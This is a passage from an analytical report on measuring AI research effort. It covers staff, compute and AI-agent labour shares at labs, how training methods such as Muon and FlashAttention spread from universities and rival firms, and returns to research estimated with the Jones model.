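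The compute column includes final training runs. Removing them using Denain and Wu's percentages raises the staff share at MiniMax and Z.ai to about 30%. But the staff column includes everyone on the payroll, and excluding salespeople and managers would lower the share again. The old estimate of a third therefore still looks possible, but is probably near the top of the range.

Whether an analyst counts stock makes a big difference at Anthropic, where nearly two-thirds of personnel cost in the third quarter of 2026 was stock-based pay. If the proportion was the same in the first half of the year, excluding stock would reduce the personnel share of the combined cost for that period to only about 16%. Stock is a real cost to the company's owners, so an analyst should normally include it, but its value depends on investors' opinion of the company as well as on employees' work.

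Douglas and Verstyuk arrive at a very different share using US industry statistics, in which payroll accounts for about 80% of the value added by research and development organisations. Value added excludes what an organisation buys from others, including rented computing power. For a lab that rents most of its chips, the 80% figure would give people far too much weight.

### Measuring AI labour

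Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research budgets that labs spend on AI labour, but the companies do publish usage figures. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent runtime as a workday. Before June, it had used less than one. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

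Most of this growth happened within a few weeks. On the OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) describes, the median stays near zero through February, reaches about $150 in June and climbs steeply to $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the jump began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was recently doubling about every month. The value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at list prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September. In April it exceeded the company's monthly personnel cost, excluding stock, though this usage includes sales and operations as well as research.

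List prices probably overstate what the companies pay for this labour. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers. On that basis, a dollar's worth of Claude at list price would cost the company around 15 cents to run. But Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can supply. If so, a chip used by its own staff could have earned the full price, and an economist would count the lost revenue as a cost. Either price can be defended, but experiments run on the same pool of chips, so the analyst has to value experimental compute in the same way.

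Runtime is no better as a measure of work done. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full workday to OpenAI's total, far more than one that solves the problem in ten minutes.

### Combining the inputs into one index

Cunningham and colleagues combine the three inputs by weighting the growth of each by its share of research spending:

growth of research effort = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

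- S_L, S_E and S_K are the shares of research spending that go to people, experimental compute and AI labour. They add up to one.
- g_L, g_E and g_K are the growth rates of those inputs, as natural logarithms. An input that triples has a growth rate of ln 3, or 1.10.

The weights are based on the assumption that managers divide a lab's research budget so that one more dollar adds the same amount of research wherever they spend it. If people take up 30% of the budget, hiring 1% more people costs 0.3% of the budget, so it raises research effort by 0.3%, provided that doubling every input would double the effort.

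Here is an example with invented numbers. A lab spends 30% of its research budget on people, 60% on experimental compute and 10% on AI labour. In one year its staff grows 2.5×, its experimental compute 4× and its AI labour 10×.

growth of research effort = 0.3 × ln 2.5 + 0.6 × ln 4 + 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 1.34

Research effort has grown by a factor of e^1.34, or 3.8. With the same growth in each input but different shares, the result changes as follows:

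| People | Experimental compute | AI labour | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.5× |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 2.7× |
| 30% | 69% | 1% | 3.5× |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 3.8× |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 4.8× |

In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples each year. They assume that people and experimental compute each tripled, so the split between them doesn't matter, and that AI labour was still a small part of spending. The last assumption is reasonable for the years up to 2024, but the usage figures from OpenAI and Anthropic make it doubtful for 2026.

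Fixed shares work badly when one input grows as fast as AI labour has. Suppose AI labour rises 250-fold in a year while its share of spending goes from 1% to 20%. This rise multiplies research effort by only 1.06 if we use the opening share, but by 3 if we use the closing share. Economists usually average the two shares, which gives 1.8. An analyst with monthly figures can do better by calculating each month's growth with that month's shares and adding up the results.

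The assumption about managers can also fail. Labs order computing capacity long in advance (12 to 18 months, according to Anthropic), so this year's shares partly reflect what managers expected last year. A lab that can't get enough chips may also have more researchers than it would choose for the compute it has. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the shares are still informative, because they show what managers believe each input is worth. The index would then measure effort as accurately as managers judge that worth.

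### Deflating total spending

An analyst who knows a lab's total research spending can estimate research effort without counting people or chips. Spending grows because the lab buys more or because prices rise, so

growth of research effort = growth of spending − growth of input prices

Take the same lab, and suppose it starts with a budget of $100 million: $30 million for people, $60 million for experimental compute and $10 million for AI labour. Over the year, the cost per employee rises 1.2×, the price of compute falls by a third and the price of AI labour halves. The lab now spends $90 million on people, $160 million on experimental compute and $50 million on AI labour, for a total of $300 million. The price index, with the opening shares as weights, is

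1.2^0.3 × (2/3)^0.6 × 0.5^0.1 ≈ 0.77

Spending has tripled while prices have fallen by 23%, so research effort has grown by a factor of 3 ÷ 0.77, or about 3.9. The direct method gave 3.8. The two methods would agree exactly for small changes, and the gap here comes from applying opening shares to a year in which the shares changed.

Choosing a price index is the hard part. Cunningham and colleagues note that no existing index suits AI research, where compute prices fall quickly and wages don't. Adjusting the whole $300 million for wage growth would make research effort seem to have grown only 2.5×. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew about 4.9× in a year. If its compute got cheaper at the recent rate for chips, whose performance per dollar rises 49% a year, the quantity of compute grew about 7×. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic buys much of its capacity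 under long contracts whose prices may not follow the market.

### Is a tenfold larger staff ten times the talent?

The index treats every employee as equal. If a lab hires the best candidates first, later hires will contribute less on average. Suppose a lab grows from 100 researchers to 1,000, and the 900 newcomers are each half as productive as the original 100. The lab then has the equivalent of 550 original researchers, so its talent has grown 5.5× instead of 10×. Later hires could also be more productive than the original researchers, since a successful lab may attract better people than it could when it was less known.

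The effect on research effort is smaller than the effect on talent, because people are only part of the budget. If staff make up 30% of the budget, tenfold growth in staff doubles research effort, and 5.5-fold growth multiplies it by 1.7. Errors in measuring talent therefore matter less at a lab that spends most of its money on compute.

One way to adjust a headcount for quality is to use pay. If companies compete for researchers, someone who is twice as productive should be able to earn about twice as much, so payroll growth would reflect both headcount and talent. Anthropic's personnel cost rose 3.5× in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and its headcount has grown about 2.5× a year, so the cost per employee rose roughly 1.4×. An analyst would record 3.5× growth in labour if that increase reflects better staff, but 2.5× if it reflects higher pay for the same quality of staff.

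The second reading seems more accurate. Most of Anthropic's personnel cost is stock-based pay, which can rise with the company's value while the same people do the same work. TechRadar calculates an average cost of $107,000 per employee per month, but that figure includes stock, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, so it is not a typical salary.

The other reason is that a researcher is worth more to a lab that has more compute. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal compute in the first half of 2026 comes to about $1.1 million for each of its 5,300 employees, or $2.2 million a year. Someone whose judgement kept a tenth of that from going to useless experiments would be worth over $200,000 a year for that alone, and much more if they directed a large project. When the compute budget grows fivefold, the same skill saves five times as much money. Very high pay is good evidence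 that labs think the best researchers are much more valuable than the average, but weak evidence that the average researcher has improved.

Douglas and Verstyuk assume that worker quality stays constant, citing the steady premium of real wages in the relevant occupations over other wages since 1970. The assumption may suit a broad category of computer workers over fifty years, but a few thousand people at frontier labs would hardly affect the average wage in that category, however much they earned.

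Quality matters even more for AI labour, because each new model does better work than the last. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI labour as the number of AI workers multiplied by a factor that depends on capability. They derive from earlier studies that a gain of one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth about as much as 16% to 35% more AI workers (an exponent of 0.15 to 0.3). Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so one copy of the newer model would be worth between 11 and 120 copies of the older one. The range is wide because small differences in the exponent compound over 16 points, and the exponent combines studies of different tasks and models. For now, an analyst can't do much better than to report AI labour with and without the adjustment.

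### Work that labs use without paying for it

A lab's accounts have no entry for the open research it reads or the free software it runs, so both the headcount and the spending index give this work a weight of zero. Yet the transformer's attention mechanism began in a university group. More recently, according to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, and MiniMax's staff count doesn't include the engineers who built Claude.

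Denain and Wu expected that companies able to copy the leaders would spend less on experiments and more on final runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai split its spending about the same way as OpenAI. Epoch AI concludes elsewhere that learning from others doesn't remove the need for experiments, because a follower still has to find out what works. Outside research seems to reduce the effort a lab needs, but no published figure shows by how much.

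Leaving out outside research can bias the growth rate in either direction, depending on whether that research grows faster or slower than the lab's own effort. Suppose half of the ideas that raise a lab's efficiency come from outside, and outside research grows 7% a year, like the number of papers. If the lab's own effort grows 3.8× in a year, the combined effort grows by √(3.8 × 1.07), or about 2×. The one-half is invented, and no cost share can replace it because nobody pays for the outside work.

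A lab's headcount can also grow without adding to the total number of researchers, when it hires people who were already improving training methods at a university. The lab's research effort rises, but the field gains only the difference between what those people achieve with the lab's computers and colleagues and what they would have achieved and published at the university.

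## How ideas and people move from universities and open research into AI companies

A lab pays nothing for the methods it reads about in papers, but the technical reports on its models usually cite them. An analyst can use those citations to trace a training method to its source:

1. Choose a model whose developer has described its training in detail, and list the methods it uses.
2. Find the paper that introduced each method, and record its date and the authors' employers.
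3. Estimate the compute that went into the paper's experiments.
4. Follow the paper's own citations back to the work that supplied the main idea.
5. Find the first leading model that used the method, and calculate the delay.
6. Look for an independent measurement of the efficiency gain, since inventors tend to choose comparisons that favour their method.

Peter Barnett took the first three steps for 36 pretraining methods in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. The methods come from the open models DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, and from their predecessors. By Barnett's labels, companies supplied 29 methods and universities seven. Universities supplied four of the ten methods from before 2020, but only three of the 26 from 2020 or later.

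Some of this imbalance arises because developers are more likely to cite their own work. Five of the 17 methods in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek. Sector labels also obscure joint work. Of the seven university methods, the one that used the most compute was finishing training on high-quality data. It took 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP, far more than the other six combined, and came from a large collaboration that included researchers at Apple and the Toyota Research Institute.

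### Where five innovations came from

The table applies the steps to five well-known innovations. The compute figures are Barnett's, and most of the gain figures come from the measurements described earlier.

| Innovation | Who supplied it | Compute for the original experiments | Delay before a leading model used it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, 2017 | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | about a year | 7.9× at 10^15 FLOP, more at larger scales |
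| Mixture-of-experts, DeepSeek's version | DeepSeek, 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 4 months | 2× to 20× for the general design |
| Rotary position embeddings | Zhuiyi Technology, 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 14 months | 1.44× in a tiny model |
| FlashAttention | Stanford and the University at Buffalo, 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 9 months | up to 3× faster, with no fewer operations |
| Muon | Open contributors, 2024 | no estimate | under a year | 1.1× to 2× |

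How much credit universities get for the transformer depends on how far back an analyst traces it. The 2017 paper that introduced it came mostly from Google, but it built on the attention mechanism from Bengio's university group. Aidan Gomez, one of the paper's eight authors, was a University of Toronto student who did the work while at Google. All the paper's experiments ran on a single machine with eight chips, which many universities could have afforded. OpenAI used the transformer for its first GPT model a year later.

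Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed mixture-of-experts models in 1991, when all four were at universities, and Google researchers applied the idea to large language models in 2017. DeepSeek's version, DeepSeekMoE, divides the network into many small experts and adds a few shared ones that process every token. The DeepSeekMoE experiments used about 3,000 times as much compute as those for the transformer. DeepSeek put the design into its own V2 model four months after publication, so the short delay is weak evidence of how fast ideas travel between organisations.

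Rotary position embeddings encode the order of a transformer's tokens. The method rotates each token's internal representation by an angle that depends on its position, so comparisons between two tokens reflect the distance between them. Jianlin Su and colleagues developed it at Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company that never trained a frontier model. Google used it in PaLM in April 2022, and Meta used it in the first LLaMA ten months later. An analyst who looked only at Meta's models would record a delay of two years instead of 14 months. In 2023 Meta researchers found that changing the speed of the rotation helped models handle longer texts, a later benefit that the 1.44× gain does not include. Their experiments used about 100 times as much compute as Su's team had used on the original.

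FlashAttention is the clearest university contribution of the five, though it speeds up training without raising algorithmic efficiency (A). The work needed hardware equivalent to two or three Nvidia H100 chips. Five months before FlashAttention, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats at Google had shown that attention needs much less memory than people thought. Meta drew on both papers for LLaMA.

### How much Muon saves

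Muon is a newer optimiser than AdamW, which has been the standard for most of the past decade. AdamW adjusts each weight based on that weight's own recent history. Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix, a rectangular grid of numbers, and adjusts the grid as a whole. It rescales each update so that no single direction of change dominates. Developers still use AdamW for some parts of the network, such as the layers that read in and output tokens.

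Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon optimizer*, reported that Muon learns over 30% more from the same data and adds less than 3% to training time. They developed it in public through the NanoGPT speedrun, where it cut the record time by a factor of 1.35. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, trace matrix-based optimisers such as Muon to methods from 2018 and to theoretical work by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who were both at MIT and are among Muon's authors.

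The speedrun model has only 124 million parameters, so testing Muon on large models required far more compute. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, ran that test in 2025. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot added weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and was already used in AdamW, and adjusted the size of the updates for different parameters. It then trained a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^23 FLOP. Moonshot later trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models that adopted Muon.

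Moonshot put the saving at about 2×, but Wen and colleagues at Stanford found a much smaller one. They compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and tuned each optimiser separately. Many earlier studies had compared a new optimiser with a poorly tuned AdamW. For a model with 100 million parameters, correcting just the learning rate in a popular recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those claimed for new optimisers. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, the best matrix-based optimisers were 1.4 times as fast at 100 million parameters and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

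If that decline continued, Muon would be worthless at the frontier. Later results are more favourable:

- *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) finds that Muon reaches a fixed loss with 1.55 times less compute. Loss fell at nearly the same rate with scale for both optimisers, so the gain did not shrink over the range tested.
- *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again measures only about 1.1× for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but 1.2× to 1.3× for a modified version, with a gain that grows as training gets longer.
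- *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tests a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model and finds that Muon stays stable when each update uses two or three times as much text, while AdamW runs into trouble.

The Nvidia result may explain why companies adopted Muon despite the modest savings in other tests. A developer who can process more text per update can spread the work over more chips and finish sooner, even if the total number of operations hardly changes.

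The ranking of optimizers also depends on the measure. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW won on training time for two small language models because the standard Muon code took up more than half of that time. Wen and colleagues note that a good implementation can keep the extra time below 10%. A lower pretraining loss also may not make a better product. Li, Gai and colleagues found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) that with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW do better after fine-tuning, and that larger models reach this point with fewer tokens per parameter. An estimate of 1.1× to 1.5× for A is therefore better supported than 2×.

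### What universities can and cannot test

Muon's history supports both sides of the argument about universities. Academics supplied much of the theory, and a Stanford group measured the gain more carefully than the company that promoted it, using hardware equivalent to about 12 H100s. But the group only tested models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, while Moonshot could test the method on a commercially important model.

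Barnett's catalogue suggests that plenty of useful research still needs little compute. About half of its 36 methods would still have been possible if regulators had capped every project at either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s. Barnett thinks these estimates overstate the effect of a cap, because researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully.

Universities do work at a smaller scale, though. Among methods that needed more than a negligible number of operations, the median university method in the catalogue took about 4 × 10^20 FLOP and the median company method about 10^22, roughly 27 times as much. This comparison includes only six university methods, which are older on average than the company ones. Some methods needed few operations but a large cluster. Testing one technique for dividing a model among chips took almost no operations but required the equivalent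 of nearly 500 H100s.

Among methods that took a significant amount of compute to develop, that amount grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If this continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028. At the prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assume, a project of that size would cost roughly $1 million to $6 million in computing alone, too much for most university groups. Barnett's totals are lower bounds, because they leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale. High costs are the biggest obstacle for scale-dependent innovations, which may show no benefit at the scale a university can afford.

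### Where new doctorates go

Universities also supply people. A 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that about a fifth of new AI doctorates took jobs in industry in 2004, and nearly 70% in 2020. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has newer figures from a survey of departments in the United States and Canada:

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry share of the three |
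|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Of the 80 additional graduates since 2022, 66 went to academia, eight to industry and six to government, so Stanford HAI is nearly right to conclude that all the growth has gone to academia. Industry's share fell by 12 percentage points, although companies still hired slightly more people. There is no sign in these figures that universities are running out of young researchers.

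The survey covers only a small part of the workforce. It counts about 460 new AI doctorates in 2024, including people who were unemployed or self-employed, while US universities awarded about 6,000 doctorates that year in a broader group of subjects related to AI software. It also records only a graduate's first job, so someone who takes a temporary university post and joins a lab two years later is counted as entering academia. "Industry" includes banks and carmakers as well as frontier labs, so an analyst can't multiply these shares by the number of graduates to estimate how many people went to work on better training methods.

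Immigration affects the supply as well. More than half of the people who earned those 6,000 doctorates were not US residents. Stanford HAI also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year.

### What researchers publish after they join a company

A researcher who moves to a company gains computers and colleagues but may stop publishing, so the move could speed up one lab while slowing down the field. Suppose the researcher finds a method that cuts the compute requirement by 10%. If the method is public, ten labs of equal size can each save 10%. If the employer keeps it secret, only that lab saves anything, and the other nine may spend compute rediscovering it.

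Some people continue to publish after they move. Su, who developed rotary position embeddings, later joined Moonshot and co-wrote its paper on scaling up Muon. Ashish Vaswani, first author of the transformer paper, left Google and now leads Essential AI. Jordan and colleagues note that researchers at Essential AI showed that Muon is especially good when each update uses a lot of text. But both cases come from a list of published work, so we can't use them to estimate how many others stopped publishing. A fair test would follow each researcher who moved and compare their output with that of a similar researcher who stayed at a university.

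Totals by sector suggest that companies have become more secretive. According to the research chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*, industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, universities produced one, and collaborations and other organisations produced the rest. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95, whereas in 2020 about as many models came with open code as without it. Industry produced 19 of the year's 100 most cited AI papers in 2022 but six in 2024. Academia produced more of these papers than industry in every year.

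The fall in industry's highly cited papers is probably smaller than it looks. Google alone took part in seven of the top 100 papers for 2024, more than the six credited to industry, so Stanford HAI must have placed some joint papers in another category. Recent papers have also had less time to collect citations, so the list may still change. The count of models has a different bias, because it leaves out methods such as FlashAttention, however many companies use them.

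### What others can learn from DeepSeek

DeepSeek publishes unusually detailed accounts of its models, so its papers are a good test of how much one lab can learn from another. DeepSeek (2026) released the V4 models with a report of more than 50 pages and made the finished weights available for download. The larger model has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. An outsider can therefore calculate its pretraining compute with the usual approximation:

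6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^25 FLOP

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish enough for this. The report also gives equations for the main architecture changes and describes some of the failures that led to them. For example, DeepSeek tried hyper-connections, a published technique that widens the path carrying information from layer to layer, but training often became unstable when many layers used it. DeepSeek solved this by restricting how the layers mix this information, so that signals can't keep growing as they pass through the network. Because the report describes the failure as well as the solution, a lab that reads it can skip experiments with the unstable version.

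DeepSeek has also learned a great deal from others. V4 keeps the transformer and uses Muon, and DeepSeek's report on the model gives credit to both Muon's original inventors and Moonshot. DeepSeek also trains V4 to predict several tokens at once. Researchers at Meta published a version of that technique in April 2024, and DeepSeek used its own version in V3 eight months later. Moonshot then based the architecture of Kimi K2 largely on DeepSeek-V3. Within about 18 months, ideas had passed in both directions between DeepSeek and Moonshot, although the two companies compete.

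Adopting another developer's published methods can save a lot of compute. Barnett estimates that DeepSeek used at least 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP on experiments for three of the methods in V3, not counting failures. Anyone can now use the results without repeating those experiments.

However, the report gives much less detail about data. It describes the training text as diverse and high-quality but devotes less than a page to how DeepSeek assembled it. If better data accounts for much of the recent improvement in benchmark scores, as Millidge argues, DeepSeek has withheld one of the most valuable parts of its method. Competitors can study the finished model or train on its answers, but they can't reconstruct the original dataset from the weights.

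The report's headline efficiency figures can also mislead anyone estimating A. When working with a million tokens of text, V4's larger model needs 27% of the operations per token that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for storing earlier tokens. These savings apply to running the model. They let DeepSeek handle longer texts at a lower price, but they do not measure how much less training compute V4 would need to match V3.2.

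### Shared progress and lab-specific advantages

If a method spreads to every lab, efficiency should rise across the whole industry. If a lab keeps a method to itself, it should need less compute than its rivals for the same performance. Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson tried to separate these effects in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They fitted this formula to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025:

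ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The score is the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, after a correction for guessing. The period effect is the same for every model released in a given period, and represents shared progress. The developer effect is the same for every model from one developer. To turn either effect into a compute saving, one divides it by 0.79 and raises 10 to that power:

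DeepSeek: 10^(0.28 ÷ 0.79) ≈ 2.3

DeepSeek therefore appears to use compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the small developers used as the baseline. The formula also allows efficiency to differ between developers, which addresses Whitfill's objection to studies that treat them all as equally efficient.

The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their existence. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress cut the compute requirement 7.5-fold, but their coefficients for other samples imply very different answers:

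| Models in the sample | Shared gain over the period | DeepSeek's efficiency relative to Meta's |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 7.5× | 0.5× |
| 122 from major developers | 2.2× | 1.0× |
| The 61 of those with less training compute | 1.7× | 1.8× |
| The 61 with more training compute | 51× | 7.4× |

The gains of 2.2× and 1.7× are uncertain enough that there may have been no shared progress. In the full sample, the entire 7.5-fold gain appears between the first and second periods, with no further gain in the third. These results don't justify converting that gain into a steady yearly rate or using the developer effects to rank DeepSeek and Meta.

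A developer effect includes data, engineering skill and distillation, some of which a company may have described openly, so it isn't a measure of secrecy. The calculation also leaves out the compute of any teacher model, which could matter for Microsoft, whose estimated advantage over small developers is about 60-fold. Among models from the same developer, after allowing for release dates, the most efficient tenth needed at least 41 times less compute than the least efficient tenth to reach the same score, so a company's secrets can't explain most of the variation.

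The study's parameter and token counts for the large closed models are outsiders' guesses, although its main conclusions hold without them. The sample also excludes reasoning models, which account for much of the progress since 2024. If labs have kept their reinforcement learning methods more secret than their pretraining methods, lab-specific advantages could now be larger than the study found.

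### Would someone else have found the same idea?

Tracing can show who published a method first, but not how long other researchers would have taken to find it. Suppose a university group publishes a method that multiplies A by 1.3, and a company would have found it a year later. The group's contribution is one year of savings. If another available method would have given 1.25×, the contribution during that year is 1.3 ÷ 1.25, or 1.04×.

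Muon may be close to that example. Wen and colleagues found that the matrix-based optimisers they tested all gave a speedup of about 1.3× on models with fewer than 520 million parameters, and two of them, SOAP and Kron, overtook Muon when training used much more data. Without Muon, labs could probably have got most of the benefit from one of the others, though perhaps later, since somebody would still have had to make it work on large models. FlashAttention also had a close predecessor, by Rabe and Staats, but their method mainly saved memory, and it is harder to say when someone would have turned the idea into a large speedup.

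Some ideas are discovered later than they could have been. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the 2020 scaling law two years after it was published, although several companies had enough compute to find the mistake sooner. A method can seem inevitable in hindsight even if nobody was about to discover it.

Simultaneous discovery is probably more common than the published record suggests. Researchers often abandon a project when another group publishes the same result, and a company that has already found a method privately has no reason to announce it. An analyst can roughly estimate how much later someone else would have made an invention by searching for similar papers from the year before and after it, and by asking researchers what they were working on at the time. These estimates still leave much room for disagreement. Forethought argues that researchers with 2026 levels of compute would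 soon have noticed the transformer's advantage, but this is consistent with a delay of anywhere from a few months to nine years.

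## How to estimate what extra research effort buys

If one group had not found a given method, another might have found it a year later, but that group would also have needed researchers and experiments. An analyst studying the whole field can therefore ignore who found what and compare the growth of total research effort (R) with the growth of algorithmic efficiency (A). Economists have made such comparisons in other industries for decades, mostly with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995.

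### The Jones model

Jones wrote the model for whole economies, with A as productivity. For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises at a given moment. The exponents determine how that speed depends on effort and on past progress:

- λ measures how much faster A rises when more people and experiments are at work at the same time. If λ = 1, twice the effort doubles the speed. If λ = 0.5, it raises the speed by only 41%, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work.
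- β measures how much harder further improvement becomes as A rises. If β = 1, a doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same effort produces. If β = 0, a team of constant size can keep up the same percentage growth forever, and if β is negative, each gain makes the next one easier.

Suppose λ and β are both 1 and a lab's effort stays constant. The lab then adds the same amount to A every year. If A goes from 1 to 2 in the first year, it reaches 3 in the second and 4 in the third, so growth slows from 100% to 50% and then to 33%. To keep doubling A every year, the lab has to double its effort every year.

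The return to research effort, r, is λ ÷ β. An analyst can estimate it without knowing either exponent. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of A, written g_A, and taking logarithms gives

ln g_A = λ × ln R − β × ln A

When A grows steadily, g_A stays the same, so the two terms on the right must rise equally fast. If g_R is the growth rate of effort, this means that λ × g_R = β × g_A, and therefore

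r = λ ÷ β = g_A ÷ g_R

Both growth rates are natural logarithms, as in the effort index.

This ratio gives the long-run effect of extra effort but not how long that effect takes. Suppose A and R have both been tripling every year, so r = 1, and management then doubles research effort overnight and keeps it at twice the planned level. A will eventually be twice as high as planned. After a year, it is 67% above plan if λ and β are both 1, but only 23% above plan if they are both 0.3. Past growth rates are the same in both cases, so you can't use them to tell which applies.

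### Research productivity in other industries

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured research productivity, the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. It found that research productivity was falling sharply in every industry it examined, while research effort rose. In its best-known case, Moore's law, keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. The paper also found a decline of about 5% a year for crop yields, and a similar decline in medicine.

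*Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017), a Stanford University release about an earlier version of the study, reports the same pattern for individual companies, with research productivity falling at more than 85% of the publicly traded firms, by about 10% a year on average. That evidence is weaker, because the study measured a firm's progress by sales, market value, employment and revenue per worker. A firm's sales can grow more slowly because a new competitor has entered its market, even if its researchers are as productive as ever.

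Falling research productivity is often quoted as a sign of poor returns to research, but r can still be high:

| Measure of progress | Its growth per year | Growth in research effort per year | r by simple division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 35% | 7% | 5 |
| Crop yields | 1.5% | 5% | 0.3 |
| US productivity, 1948–2014 | 1.4% | 5.2% | 0.27 |

MIT Sloan reports the yield growth, which is an average for corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton. The growth in effort for crops follows from the 5% fall in research productivity if yields grew steadily. Chip makers needed 18 times as many researchers to keep density doubling every two years, but r is about 5 because density grew so much over those four decades. In AI, if A and effort both triple each year, research productivity falls by two-thirds every year and r is still 1.

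The US figures come from *Estimating Idea Production*, in which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tested how much Bloom's data can support. They fitted a version of the Jones model that allows for random fluctuations and estimated r at about 0.25, close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32. But the data gave only weak evidence that researchers affected productivity at all. If λ were zero, a fit at least this good would occur about 13% of the time.

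The two series move together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that the 66 yearly changes in the data are worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. Someone already convinced that researchers drive productivity can still use the estimate of r, but Erdil and colleagues argue that the data alone give little reason to hold that belief.

Bloom and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard to match research to results. They considered studying the falling price of light but gave up because they couldn't count all the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that contributed to it. They kept only the cases they were most confident in. They also tried broader measures of research effort for the whole economy, and research productivity fell by as much or more. This shows that the decline doesn't depend on one way of counting researchers, but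 the problem of two trends that rise together remains.

### Chess programs and other software

Software is a closer comparison for AI, and Erdil and colleagues found unusually good data for one program, the free chess engine Stockfish. Its developers record how much each new version raises its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. They also know how much a faster computer raises the rating, which let Erdil and colleagues convert rating gains into efficiency gains. Doubling computer speed adds about 100 points, so a version that plays 100 points better on the same machine has doubled A.

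The Stockfish estimate measures research effort by the number of tests that contributors ran each day to check proposed changes. This counts experiments, not people, but contributors test nearly every idea the same way, so the count should track the amount of work fairly well.

They had 255 measurements of A from 2013 to 2024, which was enough to estimate the exponents separately:

- λ was 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08.
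- β was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.07.
- r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

Doubling the number of tests would therefore eventually raise A by about 78%. This time the link between effort and progress was statistically significant (p = 0.004). When fitted to the first 80% of the data, the model predicted the rest only slightly better than a model that ignored the number of tests.

Dividing Stockfish's 55% annual efficiency growth by the 23% annual growth in tests gives 2.4, almost three times the fitted r of 0.83. This ratio equals r only when A has settled into steady growth. With an r of 0.83, tests growing 23% a year would eventually sustain growth in A of only about 19% a year, so Stockfish seems to have been far from steady growth. Its efficiency also jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

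For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured effort by the number of people who published papers on each subject. Since one average can't determine several unknowns, they started from a very wide range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37, and used the data to narrow it:

| Software | A doubles every | Central estimate of r | 90% interval | Simple division |
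|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.7 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 4.2 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.5 |

SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints.

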